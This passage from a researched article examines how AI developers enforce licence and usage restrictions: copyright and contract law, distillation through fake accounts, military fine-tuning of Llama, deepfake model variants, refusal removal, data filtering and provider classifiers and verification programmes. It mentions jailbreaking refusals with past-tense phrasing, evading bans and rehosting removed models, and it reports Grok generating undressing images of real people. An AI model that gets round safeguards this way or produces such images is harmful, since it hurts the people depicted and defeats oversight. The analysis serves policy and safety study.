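Developers have the strongest commercial reasons to enforce their terms against competition, which courts are least likely to uphold. A rival model takes sales from the developer, while harmful uses such as fake endorsements for diet pills mostly hurt other people. Henderson and Lemley expect developers to sue over competition long before they sue over irresponsible use. Partly for that reason, Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly.

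### Hacking, digital locks and other claims

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or who "exceed authorized access". For years, many courts let website owners use it against people who had only broken their terms. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a purpose restriction. A police officer had searched a police database for a number plate for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to search that database and his reason for doing so did not matter under the Act.

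C has never accessed A's computers, and B accessed them only to download a file that A offered to the public. Some scholars suggest that removing a model's trained refusals might count as breaking into a part of the model that the developer closed off. Henderson and Lemley find this argument strained, since anyone who downloads the weights already has the entire model.

The hacking law is more useful to the provider of a hosted model. *License to Distill*, an analysis by Variant, an investment firm with a stake in the answer, explains that courts have accepted claims against people who used fake accounts to get back in after a company revoked their access. The company must also prove at least $5,000 in losses, and courts disagree about what counts. Some accept the cost of investigating an intrusion, while others require evidence of harm to the computer systems.

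Another federal law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. A might argue that its model's refusals are a lock, but the weights are probably not a copyrighted work, and A gave them away. Refusals are also a poor lock, since researchers have bypassed them by putting a request in the past tense. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that getting around a model's safeguards, or fine-tuning it in ways that avoid them, does not violate the law's ban on breaking digital locks.

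A's remaining options under state law are weak too. California allows a claim for trespass to chattels, or interference with someone's property, only if the property itself is injured, and B and C have not damaged A's servers. Trade secret law requires a secret, and A has published the weights. If A claims that C has unfairly profited from A's work, a court will probably see this as another complaint about copying.

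C may still face lawsuits from others. The doctors could sue over the use of their names, and public authorities can act without relying on a model's licence. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney used California's unfair competition law to sue the owners of websites that used open models to make sexual images of people without their consent.

### Negotiated contracts and other legal systems

Alsup was troubled by standard terms that X had imposed on hundreds of millions of users. He said that his reasoning did not concern contracts that two sophisticated parties had negotiated at arm's length.

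A current lawsuit may test how well a purpose restriction works in a negotiated contract, though it concerns data and not a model. Fastcase, a legal research platform, licensed its database to Alexi, a legal AI company, in 2021. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), the agreement forbade any use inconsistent with a stated purpose. Fastcase sued in a federal court in Washington in November 2025, alleging that Alexi had used the data to train and run a competing public research service. Alexi has denied any breach. Proskauer reports that the court later denied Alexi's request for emergency relief, calling the harm Alexi feared "too speculative".

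Alexi can hardly deny that it agreed to the contract. It is less clear what the stated purpose covers, because the companies made their agreement before generative AI was widely known. The meaning of a purpose clause can therefore be uncertain even when two companies' lawyers drafted it for a single database.

For similar reasons, Variant expects American developers to move towards negotiated deals with businesses. Under such a deal, the developer always has a direct contract with its customer and can require the customer to pass restrictions on. A could have protected itself better by licensing its model to a few vetted companies, but then the model would not have been open-weight.

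The answers may differ outside the United States, although Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about copyright in weights under EU and Canadian law. British law might protect weights more readily, because the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works that a computer generates without a human author and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. A court would still have to accept that a file of weights is the kind of work the Act protects.

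The EU has a separate database right that rewards investment and does not require creativity. But it covers collections of independent items that people can consult individually, and a single model weight has no meaning without the others.

Contracts may be easier to enforce in Europe than in the United States. *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) concerned an airline's limits on how price-comparison websites could use its flight data. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU database law does not stop a company from imposing such limits by contract on a database that the law leaves unprotected, although national law may. This is almost the opposite of Alsup's view. A would therefore have a better chance against B in Europe, but C would still not be a party to the contract.

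According to SpicyIP, an Indian court has rejected the copyright misuse doctrine that an American court applied in *Lasercomb*, and preemption is not an issue in India. The blog still argues that an Indian court could strike down some of these terms. Indian copyright law lets users reverse engineer software so that other programs can work with it, and a contract that removes this right may be void as contrary to public policy.

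### Accusations without lawsuits

Terms that might fail in court can still influence what people do. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel obliged to keep contracts even when the law would not enforce them, and they expect businesses to comply rather than pay for a lawsuit they would probably win. They have also seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, including against researchers who published unwelcome results. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, propose that lawmakers void problematic terms and penalise companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

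No developer appears to have sued to enforce its model terms since Henderson and Lemley's article, despite some large alleged breaches. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of breaking its terms of service. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026), it alleged that they had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, then used those exchanges to improve their own models. A few months later it made a similar accusation against Alibaba, involving nearly 25,000 accounts. Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* reports that Anthropic took that complaint to two US senators and asked for a coordinated response from government and industry.

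Variant's analysis suggests why Anthropic might prefer appealing to senators over going to court. It distinguishes how a rival obtains a model's outputs from how it uses them. Anthropic would have a strong case over fake accounts and evaded bans, because those terms concern conduct, not copying. But the companies it accuses are in China, where an American judgment would be hard to enforce. A rival within reach of American courts could buy outputs from a reseller, or train on an open Chinese model that had learned from Claude, and so, much like C, have no contract with Anthropic.

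A developer could struggle to prove damages even against a defendant who broke its rules on access. In X's case against Bright Data, the court accepted that the terms bound Bright Data but dismissed the contract claim, because the only losses X described came from the copying and sale of data. A developer would have to show that the unauthorised access itself had caused it a loss.

Developers also have to consider what they have argued as defendants. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had breached Reddit's user agreement by scraping its pages to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back in March 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* explains.

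The ruling contrasts with Alsup's, which came from the same federal district. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) reports that the judge found several of Reddit's claims involved more than copying. Reddit had alleged that Anthropic bypassed technical safeguards, some of which protected users' privacy. The decision settled only which court should hear the case, not whether Anthropic had broken the agreement or whether the state court must reject the preemption defence.

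Anthropic raised the copyright preemption defence again before a San Francisco judge in August 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). If the argument succeeds, Anthropic may escape Reddit's terms, but anyone it later sues for training on Claude's outputs could use the same argument against it.

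## What is left of a restriction once anyone can download the model?

With no lawsuits so far, the terms of an open-weight model can have an effect only if users choose to obey them or someone other than a court intervenes. Journalists and researchers have followed several well-known models after release, and their findings show how well the five conditions for binding are met once the weights are public.

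### A Chinese military model built on Llama

In 2024, six researchers from three Chinese institutions published a paper on ChatBIT, a model for gathering and processing military intelligence. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that the team had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama for military dialogue. The team planned to try it later on strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

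Meta's policy banned military and warfare uses. Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also said it took measures to prevent misuse. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, played down the result, pointing out that the team used only 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount for a language model.

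The ban clearly covered this case, since military intelligence is a military use on any reading, but the other conditions were less well met. An American company can do little to enforce a contract against an army whose own courts are unlikely to uphold it. The breach became known because the researchers described it in a published paper, and a team that kept quiet might never have been noticed. The only visible consequence was a public statement from Meta, and the researchers still had the weights.

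Cheung (2024) calls the restrictions in Llama's licence "paper tigers" and, in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, collects Chinese papers besides the ChatBIT one that were based on Llama. Researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer used Llama 2 to choose radar-jamming strategies in simulated air combat, and reported scores about 25–31% higher than before. Others at a sanctioned arms company studied using it to direct forces in military simulations, and police researchers proposed using it to summarise incident reports.

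These papers are better evidence of research than of use in the field. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and its makers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. The security firm Recorded Future goes somewhat further, judging in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA has very likely used models from Meta and BigScience, among others, for intelligence work. Examples like these are also a biased sample, because a defence contractor in another country that read Meta's policy and chose a different model would have left nothing for a journalist to find. Such contractors may well exist, and Meta took its own clause seriously enough to make an exception for American defence agencies soon after the Reuters report.

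The PLA has since needed Llama less. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months in which the PLA sought tools based on DeepSeek's models. These were a very small share of the roughly 25,000 notices posted on the procurement platform each day. Chinese military writers praised DeepSeek for its low computing costs, its ability to run on Chinese-made chips and the independence it gave them from Western suppliers. They had no reason to worry about Meta's terms. A ban on military use of one model can deny an army very little when a comparable model, such as DeepSeek's R1, is available without that ban.

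### Image models adapted to depict real people

Stable Diffusion's licence, like BLOOM's, forbids using the model to harass people. Users can adapt the model to produce pictures of a specific person, often by training a small add-on file that works alongside the original weights. They share these variants on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site that specialises in image models.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022, and uploaders added almost 2,400 of them in December 2024 alone. Not all of the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

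Hawkins and colleagues then labelled 15,349 widely used variants from both sites by hand, using each variant's name and description. The variants were based on Stable Diffusion or on Flux, a newer image model released in August 2024. About 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, including 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. Of these 2,080, 96% depicted women.

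The study is less precise about sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so they inferred each model's purpose from its labels. Uploaders had tagged nearly 5,000 of the Civitai models "sexy", but only 77 "nude". Some of the others may have had innocent uses, such as satire. But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such words in their descriptions. The count also omits variants that people share privately. The count is therefore a sound measure of how many models existed for imitating real people, but only a rough guide to how many people used them for sexual images.

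The variants also show how hard it is to say when somebody breaks a licence. A person who uploads a model of an actress may not have harassed her yet. The clearest breach happens later, when somebody else downloads the file and makes a degrading picture of her. The public and the developer can see the uploaded model, but the forbidden use takes place on a private computer.

### Terms that disappear on the way downstream

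The PLA's researchers and the makers of sexual deepfakes had reasons to ignore the terms. Many other developers seem simply to lose them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced what happens to a model's licence when programmers build the model into an application. GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and the study linked it to Hugging Face in several steps:

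1. The researchers selected 9,112 popular models on Hugging Face, those with more than 20 "likes".
2. They searched GitHub for code that named any of these models, and checked that the code really ran the model instead of just mentioning it in a comment. This left 136,375 code repositories, which used 6,999 models between them.
3. They scanned each repository for its licences.
4. They compared each model's licence with the repository's, using a table of which licences are compatible. The table included the conditions in AI licences, which commonly require an application to carry the original restrictions along with it.

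Of the 362,424 links between models and application repositories that could be assessed, 35.5% had conflicting licences. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, the category that includes behavioural-use licences, and the application had a permissive one such as MIT or Apache 2.0. Only 0.4% of the applications built on models with AI-specific licences had a licence of that kind. For copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require people to share adaptations on the same terms, the figure was 25.3%.

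The 35.5% figure depends heavily on which table is used. When Jewitt and colleagues repeated the comparison with the European Commission's licence tool, they found conflicts in only 3.2% of links, and with a table from an earlier study they found 1.1%. They argue that the older tables miss most breaches because they were designed for ordinary software and don't account for restrictions on use. That explanation is fair, but it means most of the 35.5% depends on one reading of what AI licences require.

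Another reason for caution is that an application may contain no weights, only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it. That person gets the weights from the developer's page, which displays the licence, so it is debatable whether the programmer has passed on the model in the licence's sense. The study is strong evidence that programmers rarely tell their applications' users about the restrictions, but weaker evidence that a third of the applications are unlawful.

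These licence conflicts probably come more from carelessness than defiance. Jewitt and colleagues found that choosing another licence for the application could resolve 86.4% of them. They suggest that programmers treat models like ordinary software libraries, which usually have permissive licences, and pick a familiar licence out of habit.

Restrictions can also disappear when someone adapts a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, compared adapted models with their originals. When the licence changed, it tended to become more permissive, with Google's custom Gemma licence most often replaced by Apache 2.0 or MIT. Company B did the same in the invented case about diet-pill advertisements. The researchers concluded that the pull towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement.

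When someone shares a model without its licence notice, they weaken the restriction for the people most likely to respect it. If a bank finds a Gemma variant labelled Apache 2.0, its lawyers will read that licence and unknowingly approve uses that Google prohibited. Supporters of behavioural-use licences rely on careful firms like this one to comply.

### Why breaches are hard to see

People who run downloaded weights don't have to send the developer anything. A developer may know how many times people have downloaded its model, but not what they did with it afterward. Some users will have got their copies from somewhere else.

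McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking compliance with behavioural-use licences "severely lacking". Open-source projects have long used automatic scans, manual code reviews and public reports to catch licence violations. A scan can show that a program contains a certain model, but it is much less useful for showing what the program is used for, which is what a behavioural-use licence restricts. The same code could summarise patients' letters for a clinic or intercepted letters for a police force.

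Two newer techniques might help developers enforce restrictions after release. Fingerprinting trains a model to give an unusual reply to a secret question, so that its developer can recognise it under another name. Watermarking hides a statistical pattern in a model's text or images, which a detector can find later. These techniques could show where a model or its output came from. But a developer can test a suspect model only if it has access to it, and an army is unlikely to grant that. A watermark is useful only if the output reaches someone who checks for it, so it helps with fake endorsements on social media but hardly at all with an internal intelligence report.

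Even reliable tracing would leave the purpose to be worked out separately, since a phishing email can read just like an honest one.

For now, developers depend on reports of violations. McDuff and colleagues suggest public forums where people could raise suspected violations, like those where programmers discuss open-source licences. They add that many users of their licence generator are universities and small organisations, which may struggle to find out how people use the models they release. They warn that without better tools, people may grow cynical about the licences and break them more often.

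### What developers and hosting sites can still do

A developer can refuse to give its next model to someone who breaks the restriction, and it can publicly disown the prohibited use, as Meta did with the PLA's. It can also ask a hosting site to take down a variant, which makes the variant harder to find but does not remove existing copies.

Hosting sites can enforce a rule when they put effort into it. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai for making photorealistic images of children, which the site strictly prohibits. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material and that it removed between five and ten models a month. Its rule on adults was weaker because it covered the sample images on a model's page more than what the model could do, so an uploader could comply by choosing decent samples.

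In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. A rival, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted pornographic content and celebrity models, also because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Neither explanation involved Stable Diffusion's licence. The payment companies could cut off a site's income, which the model's developer could not do.

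The ban had a large but incomplete effect. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised to save them, moving thousands to Hugging Face under uninformative names such as "Test model" and using a separate website to identify them. The 5,000 that 404 Media located are about a tenth of the deleted models, though other copies may exist elsewhere. Casual users could no longer search by name, but anyone who knew about the website could still find the models they wanted.

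It was unclear whether the models broke Hugging Face's rules. 404 Media found nothing in the company's content policy that explicitly banned models of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues had concluded that such models probably violated the policy, based on a clause about consent. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. A year later it was removing some of this material, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (2026) found that most of the uploaders Transformer had identified in an earlier investigation still seemed to have their accounts.

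Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", which let people use a model through a web page without downloading anything. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), a report by the technology watchdog AI Forensics, tested nine of the most prominent image-editing Spaces by asking them to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied. In a wider audit, only 3% of Spaces showed any sign of checking their outputs.

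AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces to see what people would ask for. It did not advertise them for sexual content, but 73% of the requests were sexual. Of those, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising a person, and 6.7% involved a minor. Direct evidence of how people use open image models is rare, and AI Forensics could collect it only because it ran the tools itself. The developers of the underlying models would have seen none of these requests.

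Two days after the report came out, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She noted that the company had reportedly said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform, and asked whether it had tried. In August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce nonconsensual intimate images, and said this showed that automatic detection was feasible.

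The two claims are compatible. Hugging Face was talking about checking every request and picture, which would be a huge and continuous task across thousands of independently built tools. AI Forensics proposed testing what each tool can do, and a site could run that test when somebody publishes the tool. The test would also stop people who have consent, as a model that refuses all nudity does, but a site might reasonably accept that.

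### Can a developer build the limit into the weights?

McDuff and colleagues expect that developers who can't trace breaches may instead try to disable certain abilities in the model. Such a restriction would be part of every copy, and nobody would need to read or enforce it. Developers usually attempt this by training the model to refuse certain requests, but these refusals do not reliably survive changes to the weights.

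Henderson had looked for a more durable method before he and Lemley wrote about the legal problems. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), he and several colleagues at Stanford proposed task blocking, or training a model to be hard to adapt to a particular harmful task but still easy to adapt to others. They wanted to make misuse more expensive, since harmful systems are otherwise as cheap to build from an open model as useful ones.

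Their algorithm repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for the unwanted task, then adjusts the model's starting weights so that the fine-tuning works poorly. At the same time, it trains the model to keep doing well on a task the developer wants. They tested this on a small language model, with identifying a person's profession as the wanted task and identifying the person's gender as the blocked one. The method largely prevented the model from learning to identify gender, without reducing its performance on professions.

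In this small experiment, the researchers blocked one task that they had chosen in advance. A developer of a general-purpose model would have to name each task it wanted to block and simulate attempts at it, and would still have no protection against a misuse it had not thought of.

A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, filtered material on dangerous biology out of training data. A quick check for certain terms cleared most documents, and a more careful classifier examined the rest. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered data, and compared them on proxy tests of knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

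The filtered models did much worse on those tests and no worse on unrelated ones. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 rounds of further training and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on biological threats, and the models remained substantially resistant throughout. Existing safeguards, which developers add after a model's main training, had generally failed to withstand more than a few dozen rounds. The filtered models outperformed them by more than a factor of ten.

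The likely reason is that the filtered models had never learned the restricted knowledge, so anyone who wanted them to have it had to supply it. A model trained to refuse requests for that knowledge still has it.

The filtered models were small compared with leading open-weight models, and a larger model might piece together more of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology left in its training data. Filtering must also happen before training, so it can't help with models that are already public. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. They therefore recommend filtering as one layer of protection among several.

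### Removing an ability from everyone

Both methods limit what a model can do for every user, whatever the user's purpose. In the Stanford experiment, an employer who wanted to reject women would find the model less useful for sorting applications by gender. So would an auditor checking whether the employer had done this, because both need the same ability. Similarly, a public-health laboratory studying how to detect outbreaks would lose knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues removed to hinder attackers.

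Leaving knowledge out of a model may be worthwhile when it is very dangerous and few people need it. Biological weapons are the strongest candidate, and specialists who need the material can get it in other ways. The tradeoff gets worse as the ability becomes more ordinary. ChatBIT answered questions and processed intelligence, which takes much the same skills as summarising news reports. To keep those skills from the PLA, Meta would have had to release a model that could not read and summarise a document.

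Filtering training data also fails when users supply the sensitive material themselves. Makers of many of the variants Hawkins and colleagues examined said they had used as few as 20 pictures of the person depicted. Even if a developer removed every photograph of an actress from its training data, someone could still teach the model her face. Removing nudity from the data would make sexual images harder to produce, but it would also affect artists and medical illustrators, and it would not prevent a fake picture of a politician accepting a bribe.

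The weakness O'Brien and colleagues found with documents could help legitimate users. A vaccine laboratory could take a filtered model and give it the papers its project needs, without changing the weights. An attacker with the same papers could do that too. Any limit would then depend on who can get the papers, and a laboratory or journal that controls access can ask applicants why they want them.

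## Can a provider police purposes on its own servers?

The provider of a hosted model can ask people why they want it and then monitor how they use it. Every request passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can record it, refuse it or close the account that sent it. Henderson and Lemley found that some providers have suspended accounts for breaking their terms. The main difficulty is telling a forbidden purpose from ordinary work across a very large number of accounts, when most of the evidence is text that users typed.

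### From a request to a closed account

Suppose someone asks Claude, Anthropic's model, for code that breaks into a web server. The person may be a criminal or a penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report weaknesses. The provider gets several chances to find out which, and learns a little more each time.

A provider learns very little at sign-up. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for security professionals, an Anthropic account is free and needs no billing information.

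The request next passes through classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as cybersecurity or biology. Sebastian van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes one interrupting his work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in September 2026. Opus 5.5 stopped partway through its answer, and a weaker model, Opus 4.8, took over. The notice he received from Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. Van de Meer adds that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user can therefore trigger one with text that somebody else wrote.

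Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model on general release, works in much the same way. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers block penetration testing, most biology research and writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the biology ones.

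A person may then review the flag, and can read the whole conversation to judge whether it looks like paid security testing or a real attack. Anthropic requires human review by default for the security professionals to whom it gives extra access. It has kept most customers of Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, out of that arrangement because Bedrock does not yet support human review.

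If the provider is still unsure, it can ask the user for proof of identity. From 8 July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to request a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the user's face. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said the checks applied to a small group whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. An outside company, Persona, carries out the checks.

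The last step is to close the account. Its owner can try to open another, and the provider may not recognise them because most users never face an identity check.

The penalties become harsher as the evidence accumulates. Van de Meer had to wait for a better answer, which is a tolerable consequence of a mistake, but losing an account in the middle of a project does an office far more harm.

### What the threat reports leave out

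OpenAI has published reports on the misuse of its models for more than two years. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, contains eight case studies. Three concern scams, including romance scams, and four concern covert influence operations, which are propaganda campaigns that hide who runs them. The eighth concerns an operation that OpenAI classes as "virtual targeting".

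These cases confirm that a provider can catch people whose purpose no single request would have revealed, but they also show that it sees little of each operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a summary of the same report, misusers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. One Chinese influence operator used different models at different stages of its work. When OpenAI closes such an operator's accounts, the operator loses only one of its tools, and the next provider may know nothing about the operator.

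Some operators return after a provider acts against them. OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes one such case, an influence operation that probably originated in Russia. This time it used ChatGPT to write instructions for making videos, apparently with other companies' models. OpenAI recognised the operation, which counts in favour of its monitoring, but the earlier enforcement had not deterred the operators.

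The reports are collections of cases and leave out the figures that would show how well the system works:

- Without the number of accounts OpenAI reviewed, nobody can tell whether its eight published cases came from ten investigations or ten thousand.
- Without the number of wrongful bans, nobody can tell how many innocent people the company shut out along the way.
- Without the number of repeat offenders, the Russian case could be a rarity or the normal result of a ban.

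The published cases include only those that OpenAI noticed and chose to describe, so they would leave out a careful operator whose requests each looked ordinary.

### A screen that is right 99% of the time

Wrongful flags matter because forbidden purposes are rare, so even a very accurate screen can flag more legitimate accounts than forbidden ones. In a hypothetical case, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are used for a forbidden purpose. If its screen catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it correctly flags 99 accounts and wrongly flags 9,999.

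| Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a forbidden purpose | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| With only allowed purposes | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flags that are right is the number of guilty accounts flagged divided by all the accounts flagged:

99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%

About one flag in a hundred is correct, so if the provider closed every flagged account, it would remove roughly 100 innocent customers for each guilty one.

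Human review helps, but it is slow. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 10,098 accounts would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year of work for one full-time employee. If reviewers correctly judged 95% of the guilty accounts and 95% of the innocent ones, they would confirm 94 guilty accounts and 500 innocent ones, so only 16% of the confirmed accounts would be guilty.

The share of flags that are correct depends mostly on how common the forbidden purpose is. If 10,000 of the million accounts were guilty instead of 100, the same screen would flag 9,900 guilty accounts and 9,900 innocent ones, so half its flags would be correct. Automatic screening therefore suits common misconduct, such as requests for sexual images, better than rare and dangerous projects, such as building a biological weapon. For half the flags to be correct with only 100 guilty accounts, the provider would have to cut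 its false alarms from 1 in 100 innocent accounts to about 1 in 10,000.

A provider could also reduce the harm of each false alarm by passing blocked requests to a weaker model. In the example, the 9,999 innocent users would get somewhat worse answers, but the 99 guilty ones would still get some help.

Anthropic's recent adjustments suggest that false alarms are common in practice too. In August 2026 it cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The model still refused help with virology and toxicology. In early tests Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared had not been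 stopping anyone dangerous. The percentages compare versions, though, and don't show what share of the remaining blocks are correct.

### Rules that providers leave unenforced

False alarms explain why a provider might enforce its policy cautiously, but they do not explain every gap between policy and practice. Henderson and Lemley found models giving professional advice that the developers' terms forbade. A question about a tax return or a rash is easy to recognise, and the developer could train the model to decline it. But many customers want an answer, and a clause against relying on the model for such advice may be useful mainly as a defence if the advice is wrong.

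In early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs. Grok posted the results in public replies, although xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people. After an outcry and investigations by regulators in several countries, the company limited the image tool to paying subscribers and later said it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothes.

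xAI was well placed to detect the misuse, because users typed the forbidden purpose into their requests, xAI ran the model that answered, and the pictures appeared on a network that xAI also owned. It had all the information that a developer of downloadable weights lacks, but it acted only under pressure from others.

A provider can have trouble enforcing its terms even when it has strong reason to, as the mass copying of Claude's answers shows. When Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers of copying answers through fake accounts, it alleged that they had already done so on a large scale. A request for help with a programming problem looks the same whether the answer goes into a program or into a rival's training data, so Anthropic could identify the copying only from patterns across many accounts. Closing some of those accounts did not stop a company that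 could create more.

A provider can fail to enforce purpose restrictions because it cannot identify a user's purpose or because it has little objection to it. Better classifiers help only with the first problem.

### One model, two kinds of access

Providers now block some dangerous subjects for everyone instead of trying to infer a user's purpose from the request. They lift the block only for users who are given access for a specific purpose.

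Anthropic's clearest case of policing purposes is a single model offered under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, Fable is available to everybody and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations can apply to use Mythos for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. The two differ in the safeguards that Anthropic runs around the model.

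Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this kind and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, in June 2026, it released Fable 5 to the public. The early partners belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure critical software. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

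The main route into Mythos for security work is now the Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) explains that the skills defenders use to find and fix flaws also let attackers exploit them. Anthropic's generally available models therefore block most cybersecurity work, and defenders need another way to get access.

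| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

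### How applicants prove a purpose

Vetting gets stricter as the permitted work gets more dangerous, much as holders of health data require more from researchers who want more sensitive records. An individual who applies for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number.

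A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence from outside Anthropic, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly listed flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been in business for at least a year, employs two or more testers with recognised certificates, publishes information about its services and produces a recent test report or client reference. A company's own testing team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government together examine every applicant for Specialized Access in depth.

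These checks give Anthropic a named purpose to judge the user's activity against, and its approval letters tie access to that purpose. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), sent in September under an earlier version of the programme, the company relaxed its safeguards only for the uses the applicant had described, and only for one account number. It reserved the right to withdraw the permission if the activity fell outside those uses.

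The letter left some safeguards in place. Anthropic continued to block ransomware, large-scale data theft, and the command systems attackers use to control machines they have taken over. The current rules also still bar users at every level from extortion, election interference and attacks that overload a service. Biology safeguards remain too, because security professionals have shown nothing that would justify lifting them. Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biology researchers.

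A certificate proves that a tester knows how to break into a computer, but not whose computer the tester will later target, so Anthropic also relies on monitoring. Members normally have to let the company retain their data, and people review activity that automated systems flag. A log can show that a member attacked a particular server, but Anthropic may still have to ask whether the server's owner agreed.

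### Customers of customers

Anthropic has also tried to avoid the trouble open-weight licences have with downstream users. Approval covers security work on the member's own code and systems. A firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval for each service it sells.

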